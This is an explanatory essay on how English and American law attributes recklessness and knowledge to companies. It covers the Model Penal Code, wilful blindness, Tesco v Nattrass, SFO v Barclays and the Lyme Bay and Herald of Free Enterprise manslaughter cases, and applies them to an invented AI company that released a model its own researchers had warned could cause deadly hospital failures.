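# How the law attributes fault and knowledge to companies, and what that means for an AI company whose own researchers warned of a catastrophe

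## What recklessness means, and why a company makes it hard to find

Corporate criminal liability is the body of law under which a state can convict and punish a company, separately from the people who work for it. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and, in both the United Kingdom and the United States, commit crimes. But most serious crimes require a particular state of mind, and a company has no mind. Courts and legislatures have therefore created rules of attribution, which treat a particular person's act or state of mind as the company's own. The narrowest rules cover only a few people at the top of the company, and the broadest cover any employee.

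The choice of rule matters for companies that build AI, because some of them employ researchers to forecast the harm their products might do. If such a forecast comes true, a prediction of the disaster by the company's own staff gives a prosecutor unusual evidence. Whether that document shows that the company was reckless depends on how the law defines recklessness and whose awareness counts as the company's.

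### The ladder of mental elements

A crime normally requires a wrongful act or omission and a culpable state of mind at the time, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI. Lawyers call this state of mind the mental element, or mens rea. If a man knocks a stranger off a railway platform to his death, the mental element separates an accident from murder.

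The clearest list of mental elements is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Many copied it. Section 2.02, reprinted in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, sets out four mental elements in descending order of fault. A person causes death purposely if killing is his conscious object (English lawyers usually say "intentionally"), and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to kill, whether or not he wants it to. He causes death recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. He causes it negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not, and his failure to see it was a gross departure from reasonable care.

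Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who needs recklessness can win by showing knowledge. If a statute names no mental element for an offence, recklessness is enough under the Code but negligence is not. The difference between recklessness and knowledge can also greatly affect the sentence. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that crimes requiring only recklessness do not count towards the 15-year minimum sentence for illegal gun possession by people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. According to the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), the reason was that a crime of recklessness does not require the active use of force against another person. Justice Kagan's lead opinion also described recklessness as less culpable than purpose or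 knowledge.

Recklessness differs from negligence in that a reckless person is aware of the risk. In 1997, Nathan Hall collided with another skier at Vail and killed him. Colorado charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, but a district court ruled that the case should not go to trial because his skiing had not been "likely" to kill anyone. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *People v. Hall* (2000), finding that the district court had misunderstood recklessness, and sent the case to trial. The jury acquitted Hall of reckless manslaughter but convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, a verdict the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld (2002). His sentence was 90 days in jail and three years' probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. Jurors give no reasons, but they probably doubted that Hall had seen the danger and were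 sure that he should have.

Criminal negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness. When Hawaii added a minor homicide offence based on "simple negligence", the state legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* described that standard as essentially a civil one. The UK's 2007 corporate manslaughter statute rests on gross negligence, which also requires no awareness of the risk, though the statute has its own test.

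### Two working definitions of recklessness

Under the Code's definition of recklessness, a prosecutor must prove two things. The first is that the defendant saw the risk and went on. The second is that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and that ignoring it was a "gross deviation from the standard of conduct that a law-abiding person would ...". Jurors judge the second by the circumstances as the defendant knew them, not as they later turned out.

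English law takes a similar position. In *R v G & R* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers behind a Co-op shop, thrown them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming that the paper would burn itself out. The fire spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed the boys' convictions. It ruled that a person is reckless about a result when he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk.

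The decision in *R v G* overturned a rule that had stood for about twenty years. *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, a comparative study by the Victorian Law Reform Commission in Australia, traces the history. Under the older *Caldwell* test, a person who created an obvious risk was reckless even if he had "not given any thought" to it. Lord Bingham thought it neither moral nor just to convict someone because another person would have seen the danger. The change matters particularly for organisations, which probably fail to think about a risk more often than they recognise it and go ahead. Since 2003, an English prosecutor who has to prove recklessness has had to show that somebody did think about the risk.

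The two tests are close, but on paper recklessness is somewhat easier to prove under the English one, which doesn't require the risk to be "substantial" and requires only an unreasonable choice where the Code demands a gross deviation. How much the wording matters to juries is less clear. The Victorian commission cites American experiments in which lay readers failed to recognise a reckless scenario more than a third of the time, even when given the simplified phrase "substantial risk". Lay people also tended to think knowing and reckless wrongdoers deserved the same punishment.

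Awareness is a mental state, so juries have to infer it. In *R v Stephenson*, which the Victorian commission quotes, an English appeal court said that the fact that a risk would have been obvious to anyone in his right mind does not prove that the defendant saw it, but will often lead a jury to conclude that he must have.

### Wilful blindness

A doctrine called wilful blindness lets a court treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Its leading modern American statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The purchase was made in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer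 to check whether its product would infringe any patent, but did not tell the lawyer that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter.

The liability at issue required knowledge that the sales infringed a patent. Justice Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that wilful blindness was enough if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. He distinguished this from recklessness, which requires only knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, whereas a wilfully blind person can almost be said to have known the fact. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk as a form of knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose but upheld the verdict because the evidence met the stricter one.

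Justice Kennedy dissented. He argued that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that such a person does not know it. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as guilty as those who know, since their guilt may depend on why they preferred not to look. That objection has force in any organisation that has to filter what reaches its executives, because an executive who reads only summaries may be avoiding bad news or may simply have too much to read.

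John Sham, Pentalpha's president and chief executive, was the person who withheld the information from the lawyer. Alito's opinion moves from what Sham decided to what "Pentalpha" believed without justifying the step. There is no need for a theory of attribution when the person who knows also runs the firm and makes the decision.

### Why a company is different

In a large firm, usually one person knows about a danger, another decides to take the risk, and a third carries out the decision. A researcher may know that a product is dangerous but have no part in the decision to ship it. The vice-president who makes that decision may not be aware of the risk, and the engineer who releases the product may have had no reason to think about the danger at all. Each of them can have a fair answer to a charge of recklessness, even though the firm as a whole did what would plainly be reckless in one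 person.

Prosecutors have sometimes responded by charging the person closest to the harm. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found no basis for charging the car company or its engineers and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, as Just Security recounts. But when a fire in a Ford Pinto's fuel tank killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford itself with reckless homicide, on the theory that its executives knew of the design flaw and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted. Just Security takes the verdict as a sign of how high the bar for conviction is, which is plausible, but the acquittal alone doesn't show whether the jurors doubted that the executives were aware of the risk or thought the risk was tolerable.

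Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes defining a company's knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably its people and systems could establish it, rather than by finding a person who knew it. The proposed score multiplies a speed factor, 1/(1 + T/τ), by the chance that the answer is right, where T is the time the search takes and τ is a reference time that suits the context. Suppose a search of internal files would reveal a danger in one hour, the reference time is ten hours, and the procedure errs 10 per cent of the time. The score is 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.82, and the company counts as knowing the fact if the legal threshold is lower. Perrier suggests that declining to run an easy search could also be evidence of wilful blindness. But the score measures what a firm could have found out, which is much closer to negligence than to conscious disregard. A criminal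 court that requires recklessness would still have to determine who was aware of what.

How much this matters also depends on the kind of case. In a criminal prosecution, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including the mental element, and a conviction carries public condemnation as well as a fine. Ordinary damages compensate victims, and a claimant generally needs to show only negligence, on the balance of probabilities. An employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work, so what the chief executive knew may hardly matter. Punitive damages fall between the two, because a civil court awards them to a claimant in order to punish the defendant. In California, a claimant seeking them must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, which is close to recklessness. To recover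 them from a company, the claimant must also tie that state of mind to an officer, a director or a managing agent, meaning an employee with real discretion over corporate policy. English courts call such awards exemplary damages and allow them in only a few situations.

### The example company

An invented case lets us apply different legal rules to the same facts. An AI company has offices in California and London. Its researchers write that a new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a failure of hospital systems, and that such a failure would kill about 1,000 people. The company releases the model, the failure happens, and about 1,000 people die, some in the United States and some in the United Kingdom. Nobody wanted any deaths, no rule forbade the release, and everyone accepts that the model caused the failure. The case has four versions.

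- Version A: the chief executive read the report and released the model anyway.
- Version B: the head of safety cut the warning from the summary that went up to the chief executive, who approved the release without seeing it.
- Version C: three teams each held one piece of the danger and nobody joined them. One team knew about the fault in the model, another knew that hospitals would depend on it, and a third knew that those hospitals had no working backup. Anyone who had put the pieces together would have arrived at the researchers' 2 per cent.
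- Version D: the researchers wrote the report, but the leaders had arranged beforehand not to receive reports of that kind.

An article in Just Security notes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its developers, since it is hard to disregard a harm that nobody could foresee. The forecast removes that defence here, because the company's own researchers foresaw the harm and quantified it.

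In Version D, the researchers' estimate complicates the use of wilful blindness, which requires belief in a high probability that some fact exists. If the fact is that the hospitals will fail, the researchers themselves thought it 98 per cent likely to be false, so reading their report would not have given the leaders knowledge of it. If the fact is that the company's own staff had found a serious danger, the leaders may well have thought it highly probable. A prosecutor would have to base the charge on the second fact and show why the leaders set up the arrangement. Evidence that they wanted deniability would support the charge far more than evidence that they wanted shorter meetings.

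### What 2 per cent amounts to

The release had a 98 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 2 per cent chance of killing about 1,000 people, an average of 20 expected deaths. A product that was practically certain to kill 20 people would have the same expected deaths, but someone who sold it while aware of that would, on the Code's wording, cause the deaths knowingly. The model's 2 per cent is far below practical certainty, so the case has to be about recklessness or a lower level of fault.

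Neither definition gives a figure for a "substantial" risk, so neither settles whether 2 per cent is enough. The Victorian commission found that English judges had described the necessary risk as "significant", "obvious", "likely" and "possible". It also reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales, the statutory law-reform body, thought in 1978 that it was unnecessary to fix a degree. American courts have held that even a fairly slight chance can be substantial if the harm would be death or serious injury. California, which never adopted the Model Penal Code, has no figure for murder either. Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour there after some 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or threatening. The trial judge thought that murder required her to know of a high probability of death. According to Just Security, the state's supreme court held that she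 had to be aware that her conduct endangered another person's life, "no more, and no less".

Whether taking a risk is reckless does not depend on probability alone. The Code's drafters, quoted in the Hawaii commentary, gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that is very likely to kill the patient, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless. Australia's High Court has held that ignoring a bare possibility of harm is enough for recklessness when the act has no social value, such as ripping a gas meter off the wall to steal the money inside. Canada's Supreme Court has listed the factors to weigh: the extent of the risk, the nature of the harm, the social value of taking the risk, and how easily the person could have avoided it.

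In the example, the harm is about as grave as a product can cause, which makes even a small probability of it more important. Suppose three more months of testing with hospitals would have cut the chance of failure from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Expected deaths would fall from 20 to 2, so skipping the tests adds 18 expected deaths. If the company gained only a lead over a competitor, that looks very hard to justify. Suppose instead that the model would have helped doctors to save 50 patients during those three months. The arithmetic then favours release, as a defence lawyer would argue. But a surgeon's patient who bears the risk also stands to gain from it, while many of the people who died in the hospital failure had no stake in the model and no say in its release. The definitions contain no rule for trading one group's lives against another's, and the Code's drafters admitted that in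 the end "the jury must evaluate the conduct and determine whether it should be condemned".

### When qualified people disagree

Real forecasts of this kind are usually disputed. Suppose an equally qualified second team had studied the same model and put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. By that estimate, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1 instead of 20.

The dispute first affects how much risk the chief executive was aware of. Both definitions depend on the risk the defendant actually perceived, so a chief executive who read both reports and honestly believed the second was aware of a much smaller risk. But one who thought the teams equally likely to be right should have put the chance at about 1 per cent, which is half the first team's estimate and still means 10 expected deaths. To believe the chance was only 1 in 10,000, the chief executive needed a reason to dismiss the first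 team altogether, and a jury would want to hear that reason.

It also bears on whether the choice was a gross deviation, or an unreasonable one. Law-abiding executives rely on respectable bodies of opinion all the time. Relying on the second team looks harder to defend if that team had never worked with hospital systems, if somebody commissioned its report after the first one threatened the launch date, or if a week's test would have settled the matter and nobody ran it. Precautions count for more when experts disagree, since a delay then also gives the company time to find out who is right.

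Hindsight makes such a dispute hard to try fairly. If the two estimates started out equally credible, the disaster shifts the odds to 200 to 1 in favour of the pessimists, because they gave it a probability 200 times higher. Jurors who know that 1,000 people died will find it hard to believe that anyone sensible sided with the optimists. But they must judge the risk by what the defendant knew on the day of release, before the disaster. The most useful exhibits are therefore those from before the release, such as the two reports, the messages about them, and any record of why the decision-maker preferred one.

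## Tesco v Nattrass (1971): only the directing mind counts as the company

Reports and messages written before a disaster show what particular people in a company knew. To convict the company of a crime that requires awareness, a prosecutor must also show that the law treats one of those people as the company. The general English rule on this comes from Tesco v Nattrass, a prosecution over the price of washing powder.

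### The Northwich shop

On 26 September 1969 Thomas Coane, a pensioner, went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, Cheshire, to buy a giant packet of Radiant washing powder. A poster in the window advertised it at 2s 11d, but every packet on the shelf cost the usual 3s 11d. Coane paid the full price and complained to a weights and measures inspector.

According to the findings reproduced in the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the special packets had sold out. The evening before, an assistant had refilled the shelf with ordinary ones and told nobody. The store manager, Mr Clement, was responsible for checking that advertised offers were in stock. He had not looked at the shelf, but his record book entry for that morning read "All special offers O.K."

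The Trade Descriptions Act 1968 made it an offence to suggest that goods were on sale for less than their real price, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. A trader had a defence if it could prove both that the offence was due to the act or default of "another person", or to certain other causes such as an accident, and that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Tesco relied on this defence, arguing that the other person was Clement, the store manager.

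The magistrates accepted that Tesco had been diligent, but decided that its own manager, Clement, could not be "another person" and fined the company £25. On appeal, the Divisional Court thought that Clement was another person but that Tesco could not count as diligent if a manager with supervisory duties had been careless, so it upheld the conviction. In the House of Lords, the prosecutor no longer disputed that Clement was another person, and the argument was about whose diligence mattered. The judges held that only the company's own diligence mattered. Tesco had trained Clement, sent him written instructions and had an inspector visit his store every week. The failure to check the shelf was Clement's alone, so the Lords overturned the conviction.

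The offence required no guilty mind, so the case was, strictly speaking, about carelessness. It became the leading authority on intention, knowledge and recklessness because Lord Reid explained in general terms when a person's mind counts as the company's.

### The directing mind and will

Lord Reid started from a shipping case, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), in which the House of Lords had to decide who should pay for a cargo lost by fire. The ship had run aground after its badly maintained engines failed, according to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018). A statute excused the shipowner from paying if the loss happened without the owner's "actual fault or privity", privity meaning roughly knowledge and consent. The owner was a company, and a Mr Lennard managed the ship for it.

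An employer is normally liable for its staff's mistakes, but this statute required fault in the owner itself. Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, ruled against the company. He reasoned that a company could be at fault in that sense only through somebody whose action was "the very action of the company itself", so if Lennard was its directing mind, his fault was the company's.

In 1944 English courts applied similar reasoning to crime, and in one case attributed a managing director's part in a conspiracy to his company. Lord Denning later compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and other staff as its hands. Lord Reid accepted the comparison but warned against treating everyone who does brain work as part of the brain. He still counted staff who exercise discretion under orders from above as hands.

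The identification doctrine that came out of *Nattrass* has two steps:

1. Find the people who are the company's directing mind and will. Normally these are the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other superior officers. The board can add someone by delegating part of its management functions with full discretion to act independently.
2. Ask whether one of those people had the whole mental element of the crime. For recklessness, one of them must have been aware of the risk and unreasonably taken it.

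Who counts as the company is a question of law, so the judge decides it on the facts the jury finds. The five Law Lords did not quite agree on the test. Lord Diplock looked to the company's constitution and to formal delegation under it, while Viscount Dilhorne looked for the person in actual control who did not answer to anyone else for how he used it. All five excluded a store manager with several layers of supervisors above him. Months later the Court of Appeal quashed a building company's corruption conviction because the trial judge had let the jury think that a housing division manager's dishonesty might be enough to convict the company.

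The second step rules out adding together what several people knew, as a court confirmed in the prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster. If a researcher understands a danger and a director accepts it without understanding it, their combined states of mind don't make the company reckless.

### Lord Hoffmann's alternative

Lord Hoffmann proposed a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council, a panel of senior judges in London. Two investment managers at Meridian, Koo and Ng, used its name to buy a large stake in a listed company as part of a plan to take over that company and use its cash. New Zealand law required a buyer who knew it held a stake of that size to notify the market. Koo and Ng did not do so, and Meridian's board knew nothing about the purchase.

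Under the ordinary rule, Meridian would probably have had a good defence, since neither man sat on its board. Lord Hoffmann thought courts should not begin by looking for a directing mind. A company acts and knows only through rules that treat somebody's acts and knowledge as its own. The usual rules are in its constitution and in the general law on agents and employees. When a statute seems to require the defendant's own act or state of mind, those rules may not give an answer, and a court should ask whose knowledge the legislature meant to count as the company's for that purpose.

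The duty was meant to make large shareholdings public. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty whenever its directors paid no attention to what its traders bought. Koo and Ng had authority to make the purchase, so their knowledge counted as Meridian's.

An English court had already reached a similar result against Tesco itself in 1993, in a case about selling an age-restricted video to a teenager. It counted the knowledge of the staff making the sale as the company's, since no director would ever be at the till. According to the Law Commission's options paper *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), the court doubted that Parliament meant to acquit large companies and convict a shopkeeper working alone.

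The criminal courts kept *Nattrass* as the ordinary rule after *Meridian*, which might have reduced it to a reading of one consumer statute. They confined Lord Hoffmann's special rules to statutes whose purpose would fail without them, such as a video law aimed at shops, which would achieve very little if only directors counted. Fraud and manslaughter are crimes that anyone can commit. Companies are convicted of them less often under the ordinary rule, but the laws still have some use against companies because a board can, for example, commit fraud by approving a false statement. Lord Hoffmann had said that a company would not be guilty of manslaughter just because an employee authorised to drive its lorry killed someone by driving recklessly. The Court of Appeal reaffirmed *Nattrass* for manslaughter in 2000. In 2011 it refused to attribute to a paper manufacturer the state of mind of the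 manager in charge of its environmental duties.

### SFO v Barclays

Finding a guilty director is not always enough to convict a company, as a case about the 2008 banking crisis showed. For decades after *Nattrass*, prosecutors had looked for a guilty director and assumed that finding one was enough, because they thought the judgment left the position of directors fairly clear.

Barclays raised £4.4 billion from investors in June 2008 and £6.8 billion in November to avoid a government bailout. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud in England, alleged that Qatari investors had demanded a commission of 3.25 per cent on the June deal, while the bank told the market it was paying 1.5 per cent. Senior executives had allegedly covered the difference with a £42 million contract for advisory services that were never really wanted. A similar contract, for £280 million, accompanied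 the November deal. The executives denied dishonesty. The finance director was too ill to stand trial, and the chief executive and three others were tried and acquitted. According to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Richard Lissack led the bank's defence, the court lifted the restrictions on reporting the rulings only in February 2020, after the last of those acquittals.

The case against the bank ended much earlier. Mr Justice Jay dismissed the charges in May 2018, and Lord Justice Davis refused to revive them that November in the High Court case *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018). Both judges assumed that everything the SFO alleged was true. They had to decide whether Barclays itself had conspired to mislead investors if its chief executive and finance director had done so.

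The SFO accepted that these men were not the bank's directing mind for every purpose, but argued that they were for the fundraising, because they had led the negotiations and controlled the deals in practice. Davis looked at what the board had delegated. It had reserved changes in the bank's capital to itself and had approved the 1.5 per cent commission. It then delegated final approval of the deals to a finance committee, whose meetings required a majority of non-executive directors. For the November deal, the committee authorised the chairman and the chief executive to finalise matters together, so the chief executive could not act alone. Jay had found that the committee did not approve deals as a formality.

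The executives could therefore negotiate the deals but could not conclude them or issue the prospectuses containing the false figures. Davis held that they needed "entire autonomy to do the deal in question" and did not have it. On the SFO's own account, the people with the final say had been deceived.

Davis also pointed out that, on the SFO's argument, Barclays would still have been guilty of conspiracy if the committee had discovered the side contracts and stopped the fundraising, because the bank's executives had already agreed on the plan. He found that extraordinary, and it is a strong point, since the company's own controls would have worked. He also objected that the bank would be in the same position whether its committee had been deceived or had joined in. That objection is weaker, because a judge could set a lower fine if the committee had been deceived.

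The Law Commission saw the *Barclays* ruling as a narrowing of the law, although some of the lawyers it consulted thought that nothing had changed. In *Nattrass*, someone outside the usual circle could count as the company if they had full discretion, whereas in *Barclays* two directors did not count because they lacked it. For a company that releases dangerous technology, minutes showing who had authority to make the final decision could matter as much as the warning itself. In Version A of the example, the chief executive read the researchers' report. If the board had kept the release decision for itself and never saw the report, the company could argue under this doctrine that it was not reckless.

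### Why size helps the defendant

The lawyers prosecuting Tesco asked the Lords to imagine three supermarkets, each with 60 staff. The owner runs the first, the managing director of a small company runs the second, and a Tesco employee runs the third. If all three make the same mistake, only Tesco escapes conviction. Lord Reid answered that the shopkeeper's counterpart was Clement, the Tesco manager, whom the authorities could also have prosecuted. That treats the two men alike, but the small company is still convicted and Tesco is not. Within six weeks of the judgment, according to Hansard (1971), an MP complained that nobody had expected the Act to let a large company escape by blaming a manager, but the minister planned no change.

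In a large firm, a warning has to pass through more people to reach anyone who counts as the company. At Tesco, a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between the shop and the board, and any of them could fail to pass bad news on. *Barclays* adds a second difficulty, because large companies also divide authority at the top. The prosecutor has to find the person with the final say on the decision in question and prove that this person had the guilty mind.

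Davis saw some force in this criticism but pointed out that no board can follow every transaction of an international bank, so boards delegate for good reasons. Medcroft and Sagan (2023), two barristers, reply that these reasons don't matter if large companies still escape liability where small ones would not. They seem right, because the rule can treat companies unequally even when a board isn't delegating to dodge liability. Critics also told the Law Commission that the rule does little to encourage good governance and may discourage it, because a senior officer who stays out of the detail is less likely to acquire knowledge that would convict the company.

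### The case for the rule, and the Law Commission's view

Defenders of the doctrine start from the idea that criminal punishment requires guilt. Lord Diplock said in *Nattrass* that the criminal law generally holds people responsible only for their own crimes. BCL Solicitors' *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a reply to the Law Commission, argues that if criminal liability is a moral judgement, it makes sense for a company's guilt to depend on someone who controls it. Victims can still be compensated through ordinary damages, and prosecutors can still charge the individuals. Davis added that the fine on a convicted company would in practice fall on innocent shareholders. The Law Commission repeats an old answer, that shareholders take a business's profits and accept the risk that its managers will run it badly.

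Davis also valued *Nattrass* for its certainty. The Law Commission was less convinced, and *Barclays* is good evidence against his view, since most lawyers had assumed that a chief executive and a finance director would count as the company's directing mind.

The moral argument is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what you think the company is. The Law Commission thought evidence could not settle whether the rule was too narrow, because some people regard the board as the real company and others do not. Someone could accept that a company can be guilty only through a guilty person, and still doubt that this person must be one of the few with complete autonomy.

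The Commission itself had changed its mind. In 2010, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, it had seen "no pressing need" for legislation, partly because it hoped *Meridian* would lead to a fairer approach. By 2022 it was offering the government three options:

- Option 1 kept the doctrine as it was.
- Option 2A attributed a crime to the company if a member of its senior management committed it, consented to it or connived in it. Senior management meant people with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities.
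- Option 2B did the same but always counted the chief executive and the chief financial officer as senior management, which would have removed the defence that Barclays used.

Parliament has since adopted a senior manager test, which Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 now extends across the criminal law. The Commission did not expect such a test to remove large companies' advantage over small ones, because senior managers in a small firm work closer to any misconduct and are more likely to know about it.

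All three options still require a guilty individual for crimes that depend on a state of mind. For crimes of negligence, however, the Law Commission thought a court should be able to convict a company that was collectively negligent even if no single person was, for instance because the company had never made anyone responsible for the danger.

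## Lyme Bay and the Herald of Free Enterprise: two companies whose staff had warned them

The identification doctrine counts very few people as the company, so it matters a great deal who receives a warning. In two English manslaughter prosecutions of the early 1990s, employees had warned of a danger in writing before anyone died. The jury convicted a small canoeing business whose employees had written to the man who ran it. Staff at a large ferry operator had sent their memos to managers on shore, and the judge stopped that case before the jury could consider the company's guilt.

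### The letter to Peter Kite

On 22 March 1993 eight pupils and their teacher set out with instructors to canoe two miles across open sea off Lyme Regis in Dorset. OLL Ltd owned the activity centre that organised the trip. According to the Law Gazette, the pupils had had one hour of tuition, in a swimming pool, from unqualified staff. Their canoes had no spray decks, the covers that keep water out. Nobody had checked the weather forecast properly or told the coastguard, and the instructors' only safety equipment was a whistle.

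The canoes capsized, and four teenagers died after more than four hours in the water. The centre didn't know when the group had left, so it raised no alarm when they were late. Its manager, Joseph Stoddart, first drove along the coast roads looking for them. When he rang the coastguard, he wrongly said the instructors had flares. By then, according to Tes' *Fatal catalogue of 'simple errors'*, the last canoe had been under water for seven minutes.

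Nine months earlier two instructors, Joy Cawthorne and Richard Retallick, had left because they were unhappy about safety. A letter to Peter Kite, the managing director, urged him to take a "careful look" at safety and warned that he might otherwise have to explain "why someone's son or daughter will not be coming home".

On 8 December 1994 a jury at Winchester Crown Court convicted both Kite and OLL of four counts of manslaughter. OLL was the first company in English legal history to be convicted of manslaughter. The jurors could not agree about Stoddart after nine hours, and the judge directed his acquittal. Kite was sentenced to three years in prison and the company was fined £60,000, as The Independent's *Boss is jailed over canoe deaths* reported. The fine was about a quarter of the company's £242,603 profit for the year to October 1992. The Court of Appeal later cut Kite's sentence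 to two years, and he served 14 months, according to Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter*.

The crime was manslaughter by gross negligence, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Kite had seen the danger. *Negligence that ended in deaths* (Dore, 1994) quotes the judge telling him, "You have been convicted of manslaughter by criminal negligence." The jury had to decide whether he had fallen so far below the care he owed that he deserved punishment. The letter surely counted against him, because ignoring a specific warning is worse than never having thought about the matter. If the crime had required recklessness, the letter would have been the best evidence of what Kite knew, but it would not have been conclusive, because he could have said that he read it as the grumbling of two people who were leaving anyway.

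Kite was plainly OLL's directing mind, so his conviction automatically made the company guilty too, as the Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) explains. The Law Gazette adds that a jury could easily grasp the dangers, since anyone can see that novices at sea need competent instructors and flares.

### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

The Herald of Free Enterprise was a roll-on roll-off ferry, which cars board through large doors at the end of the car deck. On 6 March 1987 it left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open, and capsized four minutes after it cleared the harbour's outer wall. The official toll is 193 deaths, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a UK government summary. The owner, Townsend Car Ferries, later became P & O European Ferries (Dover).

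Several people on board had made mistakes. The assistant bosun, whose job was to shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin and missed the call to stations. The chief officer had a duty to make sure the doors were closed, but took this to mean checking that the assistant bosun was at the controls. Waiting on the car deck until the doors had shut would have taken less than three minutes, but loading officers always felt under pressure to leave the berth at once. The master followed a system that the senior master had approved, and the company's standing orders did not mention closing the doors.

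Masters on the bridge had no instrument showing whether the bow doors were shut. In June 1985 the captain of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, asked managers on shore for indicator lights. His own ship had gone to sea with its bow doors open in 1983, when the man responsible for the doors fell asleep. One manager circulated the request among his colleagues. According to the 1987 report of Mr Justice Sheen's official inquiry, one colleague asked whether the masters needed an indicator to tell them that the deck storekeeper was "awake and sober". Another wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" When a master raised the matter again in 1986, a manager saw no need for the lights, because the seaman who closed the doors would be standing at the controls.

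Sheen thought the replies to the 1985 memo showed no proper sense of responsibility. He also thought that lights might well have prevented the disaster if managers had seriously considered the request. The company fitted lights to its other ships within days of the capsize.

Sheen described the chief officer's failure to check the doors as the most immediate cause, but put the "underlying or cardinal faults" higher up in the company. The directors had never asked themselves what orders they should give for the safety of their ships. He wrote that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness", and that everyone in management, from the board to the junior superintendents, shared the blame.

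### The prosecution

Before anyone could prosecute the company, lawyers had to settle whether a company could commit manslaughter. The coroner thought it could not, and relatives of the dead challenged him in the High Court in 1987, in *ex parte Spooner*. Lord Justice Bingham tentatively thought that a company could be charged. But he added that the prosecution would have to prove the whole crime against somebody who embodied the company, and could not use evidence against one defendant to strengthen its case against another.

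The inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing, and in June 1989 the Director of Public Prosecutions charged the company and seven individuals. The company's lawyers relied on old textbooks that defined manslaughter as the killing of one human being by another. Mr Justice Turner rejected this in 1990. He thought the old writers had probably specified a human killer to exclude deaths caused by animals and objects, which the Crown used to confiscate, and had not been thinking about companies, which barely figured in the criminal law of their time. A company could therefore stand trial for manslaughter if a person who was its controlling mind had committed the crime.

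That October, partway through the trial, Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. According to the Law Commission, his main reason for acquitting the company was that the evidence was too weak to convict anyone who could be identified with it. He rejected what lawyers call aggregation, which here meant adding together the faults of several people, none of whom was guilty alone, to make up a fault serious enough for manslaughter.

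The Law Commission thought the evidence about how obvious the risk was would have caused trouble for the prosecution even if Turner had accepted some form of aggregation, or had tried the case as one of gross negligence. At the time, manslaughter of this kind followed the older *Caldwell* test of recklessness, so the prosecution had to show that the risk of sailing with the doors open would have been obvious to a reasonably prudent person in the shipping business. Masters who worked or had worked for the company testified that the risk had never occurred to them. This could even have helped the prosecution, since thoughtlessness was no defence under that test. But witnesses from other shipping lines, though they took different precautions, did not say the company's system was obviously dangerous.

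The defence could also argue, as Slapper (1993) reports in *Corporate manslaughter*, that ships of this class had sailed more than 60,000 times in seven years without mishap. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the true chance of a capsize had been 1 in 60,000 on each sailing, the company could have expected to lose a ship every seven years on average, but would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of getting through those seven years without losing one. The record also included near misses, since ships had already gone to sea with their doors open and management had not acted on the reports.

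The warnings were also less pointed than the letter to Kite, which predicted a child's death. The 1985 memo asked for a useful piece of equipment, among other suggestions, and pointed out that a delay in closing the doors could be a problem. The writer may well have had a disaster in mind, but managers could read the memo as a request for a convenience, and their answers suggest that they did. This hurts a prosecution for recklessness in particular, because a manager who laughs at a warning may not believe it, though laughing at it can still be gross negligence.

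### Southall and the need for a guilty individual

Prosecutors tried again after the Southall rail crash. On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London ran past a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven passengers and injuring 151 people. The train had two systems designed to stop a driver passing a red signal, and both were switched off. The driver knew this, and had no second competent person with him. He remembered a green signal and then a red one, but not the two yellow warnings between them.

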